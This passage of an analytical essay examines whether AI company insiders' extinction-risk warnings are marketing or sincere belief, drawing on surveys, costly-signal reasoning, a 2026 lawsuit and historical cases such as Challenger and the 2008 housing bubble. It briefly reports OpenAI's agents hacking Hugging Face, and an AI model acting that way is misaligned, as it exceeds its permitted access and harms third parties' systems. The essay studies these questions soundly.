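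"We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Evan Hubinger wrote in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He put the chance at more than 10%, which is at the low end of insiders' estimates. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which the nonprofit Palisade Research published the same month. Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) mentions two of the highest estimates, and Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *AI Safety Is Not a Corporate Plot* collects others.

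| Who | Connection to the companies | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | over 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade |
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | at least 10% | Human extinction |
| Geoffrey Irving | Formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | about 50% | Human extinction, with no time limit |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI board member, formerly a researcher there | 50% | "Doom" shortly after AI reaches human level |
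| Marcus Williams | OpenAI | 70% | Extinction within three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Formerly OpenAI | about 80% | AI kills everyone |

These figures estimate different things. Williams assumes that nobody intervenes, and Christiano counts time only from when AI reaches human level. The figures also do not show what a typical employee thinks. Palisade says it found its interviewees through its own contacts, that those who agreed mostly had something they wanted to say, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her.

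### The case that fear sells

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, thinks the warnings suit the companies very well. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), he reasons that customers will trust a technology that could wipe out civilisation to answer their emails. Investors can draw a similar lesson, because companies that want to be among the most valuable in history need to sell something extraordinarily powerful, and nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end the species. He adds that the pitch has grown more frenzied as the economics of AI have become more precarious.

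Richard Seymour makes a related argument in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He borrows the term "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". A critic who warns that AI will escape human control accepts the industry's claim about how capable AI will become. Seymour also thinks the fear gives the companies a reason to exist, because they can argue that if conscientious people do not build the technology, worse people will. That argument was part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a counterweight to DeepMind.

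Critics also say that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI is doing now. Seymour's examples, summarised in Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), include employers who use the threat of automation to hold down wages, and data centres that consume huge amounts of water and energy. Marx's *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) similarly argues that the greater threat is environmental and comes from the companies themselves.

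Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, uses recent history to support the distraction argument. He notes that the European Commission's 2021 list of AI risks did not mention the collapse of society, and that politicians in early 2023 were discussing discrimination and deepfakes. In May 2023 the heads of the AI companies signed their statement on extinction. By September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating its words and praising the industry's voluntary rules, and a few months later she pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. This sequence does not show that the warnings caused the change. Governments had other reasons to regulate AI lightly, including ordinary lobbying and the fear of falling behind, and ChatGPT had just changed people's views of what the technology could do.

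Finally, the warnings may win the companies favourable rules. This would be regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. In *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid*, Ahmed (2026) accuses AI companies of using unproven warnings to justify restrictions on their smaller rivals. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* suggests a broader aim, which is to make people ask how to build such systems rather than whether to.

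Few of these critics' arguments depend on the insiders lying. Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, and Serazio thinks the warnings work as advertising whether or not anyone intends it. "It can be *both* alarmist and advertising," he writes, and he accepts that the risks can be real. This is the most defensible version of the marketing view, but it does not support the argument from commercial conduct, which requires the warnings to be insincere or mistaken.

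### Who was worried before there was anything to sell

Alexander thinks that all stories of a corporate plot are "clearly false", partly because the founders' warnings predate the companies they founded. He reproduces the record of a 62-page debate from October 2013 in which Amodei, who did not then work in technology, discussed with Yudkowsky and others how to prevent superintelligence from destroying humanity. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei worried on a podcast about an arms race in which companies neglect safety. Altman gave his 2015 warning, in which he also asked governments to regulate superhuman machine intelligence, ten months before he started OpenAI. Musk said in 2014 that AI researchers were "summoning the demon", a year before he helped to found OpenAI.

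In *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, Mark O'Connell (2026) recalls spending months with people who feared superintelligence. This was about a decade ago, when AI barely existed as a commercial product. He did not find their argument convincing then, but he had no doubt that they believed it.

The chronology rules out the idea that these leaders invented the fear to promote their chatbots, but the fear may still have been good for business. Seymour could fairly say that it helped raise money for OpenAI, and people who sincerely hold a profitable belief have less reason than others to question it.

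If warnings of extinction were good marketing, we would expect the largest sellers of AI to use them too. The journalist Garrison Lovely checked this in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, published by Obsolete in December 2024. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had said "more hysterical" when asked whether the fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical. Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called it "overhyped". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most AI runs on, had compared AI to a microwave oven. Among the heads of the biggest technology companies at the time, only Elon Musk had said explicitly that AI threatens humanity's existence.

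Lovely also found that Altman and Amodei sounded more cheerful as their companies grew. In November 2023 Altman said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct."

A reader of Lovely's essay reasonably objected that AI companies sell different things. A company that lets anyone download its models gains if people think they are harmless, while one that sells access to a secret model gains if people think such models are too dangerous to give away. So Meta's reassurances don't show that warnings would be bad marketing for OpenAI. But this difference doesn't explain why OpenAI's own chief executive toned down his warnings.

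In 2026 both men started warning again, as their companies prepared to sell shares. The timing is not much use for deciding whether the warnings are marketing or sincere, because OpenAI's agents also hacked Hugging Face in July, which would give someone sincere a reason to warn.

Alex Kantrowitz argued in Big Technology in September that if the warnings were a marketing campaign, it was a massive failure, because they invite politicians to pause data centres just when the companies must grow to justify their valuations. He thought they might also hurt both companies' share listings. Anthropic's listing raised a record sum ten weeks after Coxon resigned, so the warnings hurt it less with investors than he expected. Eleven days after the listing, Amodei asked Congress to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. A campaign to sell shares would probably have ended with the sale, though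 this is not conclusive, because Anthropic will need to raise more capital.

### Would the rules favour the incumbents?

Regulatory capture is the most plausible of the commercial explanations, because a company can believe in a danger and still prefer the remedies that suit it. The evidence for it is mixed. Lovely points out that Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, the first serious attempt to impose binding safety rules on frontier AI in the United States, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Companies that wanted regulation might have been expected to support the bill, but it applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Because it would have burdened large developers and spared small ones, a company that hoped to use regulation against small rivals would have opposed it too.

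Amodei's 2026 proposals would also mainly burden the largest developers, including Anthropic, which makes them ill-suited to crushing start-ups. However, as Karpf objected, a limit on the speed of AI development favours whichever company is ahead.

Even clear evidence of regulatory capture would not show whether the danger is real. DuPont gained from the treaty that restricted CFCs, but CFCs were still destroying the ozone layer.

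### What researchers outside the companies think

Alexander's other main point is that experts with no stake in the frontier developers are also worried. He relies on surveys by Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers four times since 2016.

The 2023 round, which Grace and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power by humanity. The median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

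Grace's team ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the researchers sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. They received 2,052 responses, a rate of about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. The median answer to the same question had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. When the researchers pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

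Respondents gave these answers two years ago, long before the events of 2026. The low response rate is also a weakness, because worried people may be more likely to reply to a survey about AI risk. In a small experiment at Harvard, the organisers of a public event on AI existential risk asked their audience a slightly altered version of the question beforehand, and the median answer was in the 40–60% range. The audience differed from AI researchers in many other ways, but the result shows that a self-selected group can give a very different number. Grace defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, arguing that misunderstandings have led people to underrate it.

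The wording of a question also affects the answers. Respondents to the latest survey gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the researchers asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Since rewording a question can move the answer by 56 years, the difference between 5% and 10% is too small to mean much.

Other surveys ask about different things, so their results do not simply confirm or contradict Grace's:

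- In a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio cites, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer freely. Someone can consider extinction a real possibility and still worry more about other things.
- *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 272 experts in late 2025. They gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changes. But "catastrophic" included a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction.
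- The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in the first nine days of October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, another 33% found it somewhat plausible, and 8% found it not at all plausible. The sample is small, but these are the only answers here that postdate the Coxon affair.

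Alexander goes too far when he says that people inside AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than people outside. Grace and colleagues think their survey probably under-represents staff at frontier companies, so it cannot be used to compare the two groups. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and found that the academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the company staff. Still, 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks.

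The surveys therefore show only that many people who do not work for the frontier developers think the risk is well above zero, so the worry would not disappear if everyone ignored the companies. A critic could reply that academics got the idea from the industry. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball complains that society has let the AI industry set the terms of the debate. That may be true of public opinion in 2026, but it explains academics' worry less well, because Nick Bostrom and others had set it out in detail before ChatGPT existed.

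### What a motive can show

A sceptic may still be sure that Amodei warns of catastrophe because it makes money. What should the sceptic then conclude about the danger?

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways new information can defeat a reason for believing something. Suppose a wall looks red. If a reliable friend tells you that it is white, you have a reason to think it is not red, which Pollock called a rebutting defeater. If you learn instead that a red lamp is shining on it, you have an undercutting defeater. You can no longer judge the wall's colour by looking, since a white wall would look the same, but you have not learned that it isn't red.

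A commercial motive can remove a warning's value as evidence of risk without being evidence that the risk is absent. Suppose someone gives a serious risk a 10% probability and thinks an AI company is twice as likely to warn if the danger is real. A warning should raise their estimate to about 18%. If they then learn that the company would have warned either way, because warnings are good for business, they should return to 10%. The motive gives them no reason to go lower.

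People who conclude that the danger isn't real because the warnings are marketing commit the genetic fallacy, which means judging a claim false because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him when he dozed off and saw a snake seize its own tail. The dream is a bad reason to believe in the ring, but chemists could not refute him by pointing to it. Yudkowsky and Soares write on the website for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies that whether talk of AI danger is profitable does not affect whether the danger is real.

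Only the last step is fallacious. Asking about motives is reasonable when someone's word is the main evidence, as it largely is for an outsider who reads that Hubinger puts the risk above 10%.

A commercial motive could count against the danger itself in one way. If companies exaggerate mainly when their products disappoint, dire warnings suggest weak products, which are less likely to be dangerous. Serazio's remark about precarious economics comes close to this argument. But the pattern in 2026 does not fit it. Anthropic has warned more insistently than OpenAI, yet its revenue has grown rapidly while OpenAI's has recently stalled.

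### How much interest distorts

Sceptics are right that money changes what people conclude. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 reviews. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. After accounting for each article's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, Barnes and Bero found that only industry ties predicted its conclusion.

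The effect is smaller in medicine, where regulators and journals check the work more closely, but still present. Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding, in a review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Standard checks for bias did not explain the difference, and sponsored studies were better at keeping participants and researchers from knowing who had received which treatment.

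The tobacco figures also illustrate Pollock's distinction. Passive smoking does cause disease, yet 94% of the industry-linked reviews called it harmless. Such reviewers could call a harmless product harmless at most 100% of the time, so their verdict has a likelihood ratio (harmful to harmless) of at least 0.94, which makes it almost no evidence of safety. A reader in 1998 was right to ignore those reviews. But the evidence that passive smoking was harmful came from studies of people who breathed the smoke, and the reviewers' industry ties only removed a reason to doubt those studies.

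In both cases people had a financial incentive to praise the product and play down its harms. If AI followed the usual pattern, outsiders should be more suspicious of companies that say their product is safe than of companies that say it may kill everyone. Anyone who calls the warnings marketing has to argue that AI is an exception, and perhaps it partly is, for the reasons Serazio gives. But many people with money in AI offer reassurance instead. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, says he isn't worried, and he runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Huang has perhaps gained more from the AI boom than anyone. A reader who discards Amodei's warnings because of his shares should also discard LeCun's and Huang's reassurances.

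People outside the companies can also benefit from warning about AI. Kantrowitz notes that those who speak out can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at campaign groups, and Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell. Discounting the views of everyone with a large stake leaves people such as Bengio and the academics in Grace's surveys, whose stake is smaller though not zero. They are divided on whether to worry.

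### Words that cost something

A speaker's motive matters less when they stand to lose something by making a statement. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that people can make without losing anything or committing themselves to anything. Cheap talk can still be informative, as when a friend tells you which restaurant they will be waiting in, but it is of little use when the speaker would gain by misleading you. A "costly signal" is an act that would not be worthwhile for someone who did not hold the belief it expresses. A "statement against interest" harms the person who makes it. American courts normally exclude second-hand testimony, but they can admit such a statement if the speaker is unavailable, on the theory that reasonable people do not damage themselves with claims they think are untrue.

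Executives give up almost nothing by signing a joint statement. Kayser-Bril points out that executives including Musk called for a moratorium on new AI models in March 2023 and that none of them kept to it. Musk announced his own AI company that July.

Publishing an estimate is a little riskier for an employee, because the employer might punish it and journalists will quote the number under the employee's name for years. Seymour thinks Anthropic approved of Hubinger's post, and if so, Hubinger risked little by publishing it. Hubinger also admitted in the post that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which a publicist would probably have cut.

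Resigning and giving up shares costs much more than issuing a warning. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," Coxon told Axios after leaving without his shares in the company. He gave up less than he might have, because he kept his OpenAI shares, and after 115 million views he will have plenty of job offers. Kokotajlo's case is clearer. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he stood to lose about $2 million in equity. He could not have known that refusing would make him well known.

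Resignations are rare, so staying at a company is only weak evidence that an employee does not fear a catastrophe. Critics such as Defector's columnist see the many worried people who stay as evidence that the fear is not serious. As a made-up example, suppose that 2% of employees who fear a catastrophe resign and give up shares over it, and that 0.1% of those who do not fear one do the same, perhaps to make a name for themselves. An observer who was 50% sure that an employee was afraid would become 95% sure if the employee resigned, but would only drop to 49.5% if the employee stayed. Worried employees may also stay because they think their work reduces the risk. Nanda said he would leave Google DeepMind if he did not believe that his work there did so directly.

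Withholding a model, or delaying the next one, costs more money than any of these. Anthropic has suspended general releases of new frontier models, and an OpenAI spokesman said this autumn that the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, as Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports. But an expensive act is a good signal of a belief only if it would be less attractive to someone without that belief, and companies have other reasons to hold a model back. OpenAI made its statement after Florida had asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. A company can also keep using a withheld model for its own research. And it may withhold a model because it fears misuse by hackers, which is much easier to believe in than extinction. So the resignations, which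 cost much less in total, are probably better evidence of a fear of catastrophe than the pauses.

All of these acts are evidence of what people believe. Kokotajlo's $2 million is strong evidence that he meant what he said, but very weak evidence that the 80% figure is right.

### The lawsuit of November 2026

An executive's warning is against the company's interest if it harms the company more than it helps. Such warnings now carry a new legal risk, because plaintiffs are citing them in a lawsuit. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofit organisations, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They rely heavily on statements by the companies' leaders. According to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, the complaint refers to the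 companies' acknowledgments that their technology could someday destroy humanity. The statements the plaintiffs cite include Musk's 2023 remark to Fox News that AI could lead to "civilization destruction".

Athrappully (2026) sets out the legal argument in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*. The plaintiffs sued under Section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, which prohibits unfair competition. They say the companies are violating the state's policy of developing frontier AI safely, creating a public nuisance and endangering computer systems, and they cite the hacking of Hugging Face. They also invoke a California law that bars developers from using the AI's autonomy as a defence. They want an immediate order barring each defendant from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model.

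The plaintiffs and the sceptics both start from the fact that the companies warn of catastrophe and sell the technology anyway. The sceptics conclude that the warnings are false, while the plaintiffs conclude that the selling is unlawful. Newport had raised both possibilities and called both monstrous.

The suit partly supports Kantrowitz's view that warnings are a strange way to promote a company, since the plaintiffs cite the warnings as evidence in asking for the companies' research to be shut down. But speaking out may have done the companies less harm than this suggests, because Meta is also a defendant even though Zuckerberg spent years calling the fear overblown.

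Lawsuits also count against the claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October allege that ChatGPT coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. In the same suits, they ask the courts to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models share human values.

AI executives now have a legal reason to say less about catastrophe in public, whatever they think. If Amodei or Altman sounds calmer next year, he may be just as afraid as before.

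## How well insiders' beliefs track danger

The argument from commercial conduct assumes that developers are best placed to know how dangerous AI is. In one respect they clearly are, because they work with models that nobody else can use yet and run tests whose results they need not publish. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it was withholding a model called Claude Mythos Preview because it was so good at breaking into software. According to Romero's *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, which outsiders could not have known until Anthropic told them.

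But this knowledge was about an existing model. Hubinger and Coxon fear later systems, which nobody has tested, so insiders have to predict what those will do. How much outsiders can learn from these predictions depends on P(B|R), the chance that insiders would believe in the risk if it were real, and P(B|not R), the chance that they would believe in it if it were not. Nobody can measure either number for AI, but people in other fields have had to judge dangers close to them, sometimes with their own money or lives at stake.

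### Bankers and their own houses

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages together and sold investors shares of the repayments, a practice called securitisation. When house prices collapsed, many people assumed that the staff who did this had known it was coming. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tested this by looking at what the staff did with their own homes. Someone who expected a crash might still sell bad mortgages at work for a bonus, but would be unlikely to buy a second house.

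"Wall Street and the Housing Bubble" sampled 400 mid-level securitisation staff from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference in early 2006 and used public records to trace the homes they bought and sold. It did the same for 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property and 400 stock analysts who did not cover housebuilders. The analysts worked for similar firms and their incomes also rose during the boom, so a sudden increase in pay is unlikely to explain all of the difference between them and the securitisation staff.

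If the securitisation staff had seen the crash coming, they should have sold homes between 2004 and 2006, or at least stopped buying them, but they did neither. In 2005 they bought a second home or moved to a more expensive one 12.1 times for every 100 homeowners among them, compared with 7.0 for the analysts and 8.2 for the lawyers. After adjusting for age and for how many people already had several homes, Cheng and colleagues found that the gap with the analysts was too large to be plausibly due to chance, but the gap with the lawyers was not. The gap with the analysts was wider in Southern California, where the bubble was bigger, than around New York.

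They also estimated each group's returns on property between 2000 and 2010. The securitisation staff's return was 4.5 percentage points lower than the analysts'. Staff who sold mortgage investments did worse with their own homes than staff who bought mortgage investments, although the public most suspected the sellers of knowing better.

Cheng and colleagues could not see everything the staff owned, so some may have protected themselves in ways the study missed, although betting against house prices was difficult at the time. The staff may also have known that loans to poor borrowers were bad without expecting prices to fall in their own neighbourhoods. Or they may have reasoned well from everything they knew and still been unable to spot the bubble. That last possibility should not reassure anyone who relies on insiders, because it would mean that good information and sound reasoning were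 not enough.

Their bosses seem to have been equally surprised. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, studied the chief executives of 95 American banks. At the end of 2006 the median chief executive held shares and options in the bank worth more than eight times that year's pay. By the end of 2008 the average chief executive had lost $31.5 million on shares and the median one $5.1 million. More than three-quarters had reported no sales of shares, and none had reported hedging against a fall in the price, though the rules required them to disclose it. Banks whose chief executives had the most money riding on the share price did worse in the crisis, so either having more at stake did not make them more careful or the extra care did not work.

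Fahlenbrach and Stulz conclude that the chief executives did not see the crisis coming and that badly designed pay did not cause it. *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform* sets out the opposing view on pay, that it encouraged executives to take excessive risks that benefited them at the expense of long-term shareholders. An executive who had collected large bonuses for years could lose $5 million and still come out far ahead. Keeping shares is therefore weaker evidence than buying a second house that insiders sincerely missed the danger.

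### Engineers and managers

Insiders can also disagree widely with each other. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with working engineers giving the higher estimates of risk and managers the lower ones. As Feynman pointed out in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

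He also collected estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would make a mission fail:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure per mission |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer who consulted for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Closeness to the engines does not explain this pattern. The engines' builders estimated a risk more than thirty times lower than the engineers at Marshall did, and the highest estimate came from someone who worked for neither organisation.

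The managers could have consulted launch records. Of nearly 2,900 launches of solid-fuel rockets, the type that destroyed Challenger, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials argued that the records came from rockets without crews and so did not apply to the shuttle.

NASA officials also misread their own near misses. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets. In one case the erosion went a third as deep as a cut that had made a seal fail in a test, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion was a warning that the engineers did not understand what was happening. Each time a shuttle returned safely, officials became more willing to accept the same fault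 on the next flight, which Feynman compared to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

NASA flew 135 shuttle missions before retiring the shuttle in 2011 and lost two, Challenger and Columbia, or about 1 in 68. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million.

Feynman was not sure whether NASA's managers believed their own estimate of the danger. They may have wanted to reassure the government that paid for the programme, or they may have believed the estimate because they hardly communicated with the engineers. Either way, an outsider who saw NASA keep launching could have learned what the managers were willing to do, but not that NASA's engineers put the danger a thousand times higher.

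AI companies may not have this problem. Samuel Marks wrote that Anthropic's more senior employees tend to be more concerned, the reverse of what Feynman found at NASA. But developers can still misread near misses as NASA officials did with the seals, for example by treating the limited damage from the Hugging Face hack as a sign that such agents are safe.

### Staking one's life

One might expect people to judge a danger better when it could kill them. NASA's managers did not have to fly on the shuttle, but heads of AI companies who fear extinction believe AI could kill them too.

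Stockton Rush ran OceanGate, which took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible called Titan, and he often piloted it himself. Titan's hull was largely carbon fibre, which engineers rarely use for crewed vessels at that depth, and OceanGate chose not to have an independent body certify it. In 2018 the company dismissed its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, after he reported concerns about the hull. The same year, more than thirty specialists drafted a letter warning Rush that the company's approach could end in catastrophe. Rush complained that people in the industry were using safety as an argument against innovation. Titan later reached the wreck about a dozen times. On 18 June 2023 it imploded on the way down, killing Rush and the four people with him.

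Rush showed his confidence about as convincingly as anyone could, so passengers could reasonably have concluded that he was sincere. But they would have learned much more about the danger from the specialists' letter. OceanGate had also dismissed Lochridge, who doubted the hull, so the remaining staff probably looked more united than the evidence justified.

Airline pilots also trust their lives to their aircraft, and they are nearly always right to. Their confidence is a better guide than Rush's because it rests on millions of earlier flights, independent certification and public accident investigations, whereas Titan had only the record of its own few dives.

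### How calm spreads

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published an experiment in which smoke came through a vent while students filled in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. Of those sitting with two people whom the experimenters had secretly told to ignore it, only 10% did.

Latané and Darley also tested groups of three students who all knew nothing about the experiment. According to a psychology textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, someone reported the smoke in only three of the eight groups, even though it eventually filled the room. If each student had been as likely to act as a student sitting alone, someone would have reported it about 98% of the time.

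Most of those who stayed in their seats told the experimenters afterwards that they had decided the smoke was something harmless, such as steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Each student had looked at the others, seen no alarm, and sincerely concluded that there was no fire.

Someone who joins an AI company may do something similar. The danger is unclear, and their clever, well-informed colleagues are all working as usual. Outsiders may then take the fact that several thousand people keep working there as several thousand separate judgments that the work is safe.

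Agreement among insiders is much stronger evidence when they reached their views independently. In the made-up example used earlier, learning that the leaders are unworried lowers a 10% probability of serious risk to 5.3%. Learning that ten people had each reached that view independently would lower it to about 0.01%. If nine of them were unworried just because the tenth was, the probability would fall only to 5.3%.

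The smoke experiment is an imperfect model of a company, because the students were strangers and had only a few minutes, whereas employees have years to talk to each other. The effect of bystanders also depends on how obvious the danger is. *The Psychologist* describes a study in which participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and thin, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, but only 6% of those sitting with another supposed participant did. When he was large and brutal, the other person's presence made almost no difference (44% helped when alone and 40% when accompanied). *The Bystander-Effect*, a review that pools many experiments of this kind, reports that the presence of others matters less when they are not strangers and when they are ordinary participants rather than actors told to do nothing.

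Some employees of AI companies have spoken up, as the July letter and the public support for Coxon show. But catastrophic AI risk is more like smoke from a vent than an obvious attacker, and people are most influenced by others' reactions when a danger is ambiguous. Alarm can also spread this way, as sceptics of the insiders' warnings point out.

### The model that OpenAI held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it feared people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who helped write the announcement, later co-founded Anthropic.

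OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages so that people could study each version before the next one came out. MIT Technology Review reports that the version published in February was 8% of the full size and that one about a quarter of the full size followed in May. Selected research institutions studied the complete model before it came out in November. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the harms OpenAI feared had not appeared by then, and alternatives to GPT-2 were already available. Since others had access to similar technology, OpenAI's caution can't be the main reason the harms didn't appear.

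The fear about GPT-2 now looks exaggerated. Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024) notes that anyone could by then train a model of the same class from scratch for about $20. The researchers who built GPT-2 could test it as much as they liked, yet they worried about something that proved nearly harmless. In the formula's terms, this is a case of B without R.

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 is only weak evidence that insiders overestimate danger. OpenAI wrote that it was not sure the decision was right, and called it an experiment. Someone who sees a 10% chance of harm and delays a release for nine months has not made a mistake just because no harm follows. OpenAI was also worried about spam and propaganda, not extinction, so the episode is little evidence of how accurately its staff would judge a much larger danger.

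Looking back on GPT-2, Clark compared forecasting AI risk to financial trading, where people can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of getting the timing right (quoted by Willison). The comparison fits well, because cheap machine-written spam and fake articles did become common once models improved.

*The revenge of Claude Mythos*, by Gary Marcus, argues that Anthropic's handling of Mythos repeated OpenAI's 2019 routine with GPT-2, with some of the same people. Marcus points out that after warning how dangerous the model was, Anthropic added some safeguards and put it on sale. Romero is inclined to think that the worry about GPT-2 was genuine, but sees an important difference. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because it did not know what people might do with the model, whereas Anthropic withheld Mythos because it did know. Anthropic also gave partners including Apple, Google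 and Microsoft access to Mythos so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers did. Marcus may be right that Anthropic loves publicity, but outsiders could test this warning, because a software company can check for itself whether a reported flaw is real.

### When insiders' beliefs are informative

Housing, Challenger and Titan are famous because insiders misjudged the danger. Like the cigarette and PFAS cases, they are not a random sample, so P(B|R) must be higher in general than these three suggest. The cases can still show which conditions make insiders' judgment better or worse.

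NASA is a useful comparison because it handled the shuttle's software well while handling its rockets and engines badly. A separate group tested the software as if it were a customer, actively looking for the programmers' mistakes. Any error found at that stage counted as a serious failure, and investigators traced its cause. Only about six had been found. Feynman rated this system as of the highest quality and saw none of the gradual self-deception he had found with the rockets and engines. The managers and the programmers may have been equally sincere, but independent testers regularly showed the programmers when they were wrong.

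Securitisation staff had no such correction. House prices rose year after year, so optimism stayed profitable until the market suddenly turned, and few of them had ever worked through a nationwide fall. Their colleagues and rivals were making the same bet, so agreement among them was weak evidence that the bet was safe.

AI insiders are in a good position to judge what today's models can do, because they can test them thousands of times and outsiders can check many of the results. For the belief that a model could break into banks, P(B|R) would therefore be high and P(B|not R) low. Forecasts about superintelligence are harder to check because there are no past cases, and a developer may not get a second chance to learn from a mistake. The forecasters also know one another, read the same arguments and move between the same few companies, so their views are not independent.

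That should bring the two probabilities closer together. Suppose leaders would believe in a serious risk 60% of the time if it were real and 45% of the time if it were not. Someone who initially put the probability of the risk at 10% should then lower it to 7.5% if they learned for certain that the leaders were unworried, and raise it to 12.9% if they learned for certain that the leaders were worried. Commercial conduct should move their estimate less in either direction.

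These numbers are guesses, and AI companies could give outsiders a reason to revise them. The independent evaluators that Amodei has proposed would resemble NASA's software testers if they could publish their findings and did not depend on the company for their jobs. Before training a new model, insiders could also record what they expect it to be able to do and how they expect it to misbehave, then publish those predictions with the results. Hassabis's forecast for AGI moved so far in 2026 that a run of correct short-term predictions would be a much better reason to trust his next estimate than his access to Google's models.

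## What investors and insurers reveal

Unlike executives, shareholders are not racing anybody and can move their money whenever they like. This suggests a market version of the argument from commercial conduct: if a catastrophe were likely, some of the many professional investors would have noticed, and prices would reflect it. Instead, investors paid $81.3 billion for new Anthropic shares ten weeks after Coxon resigned.

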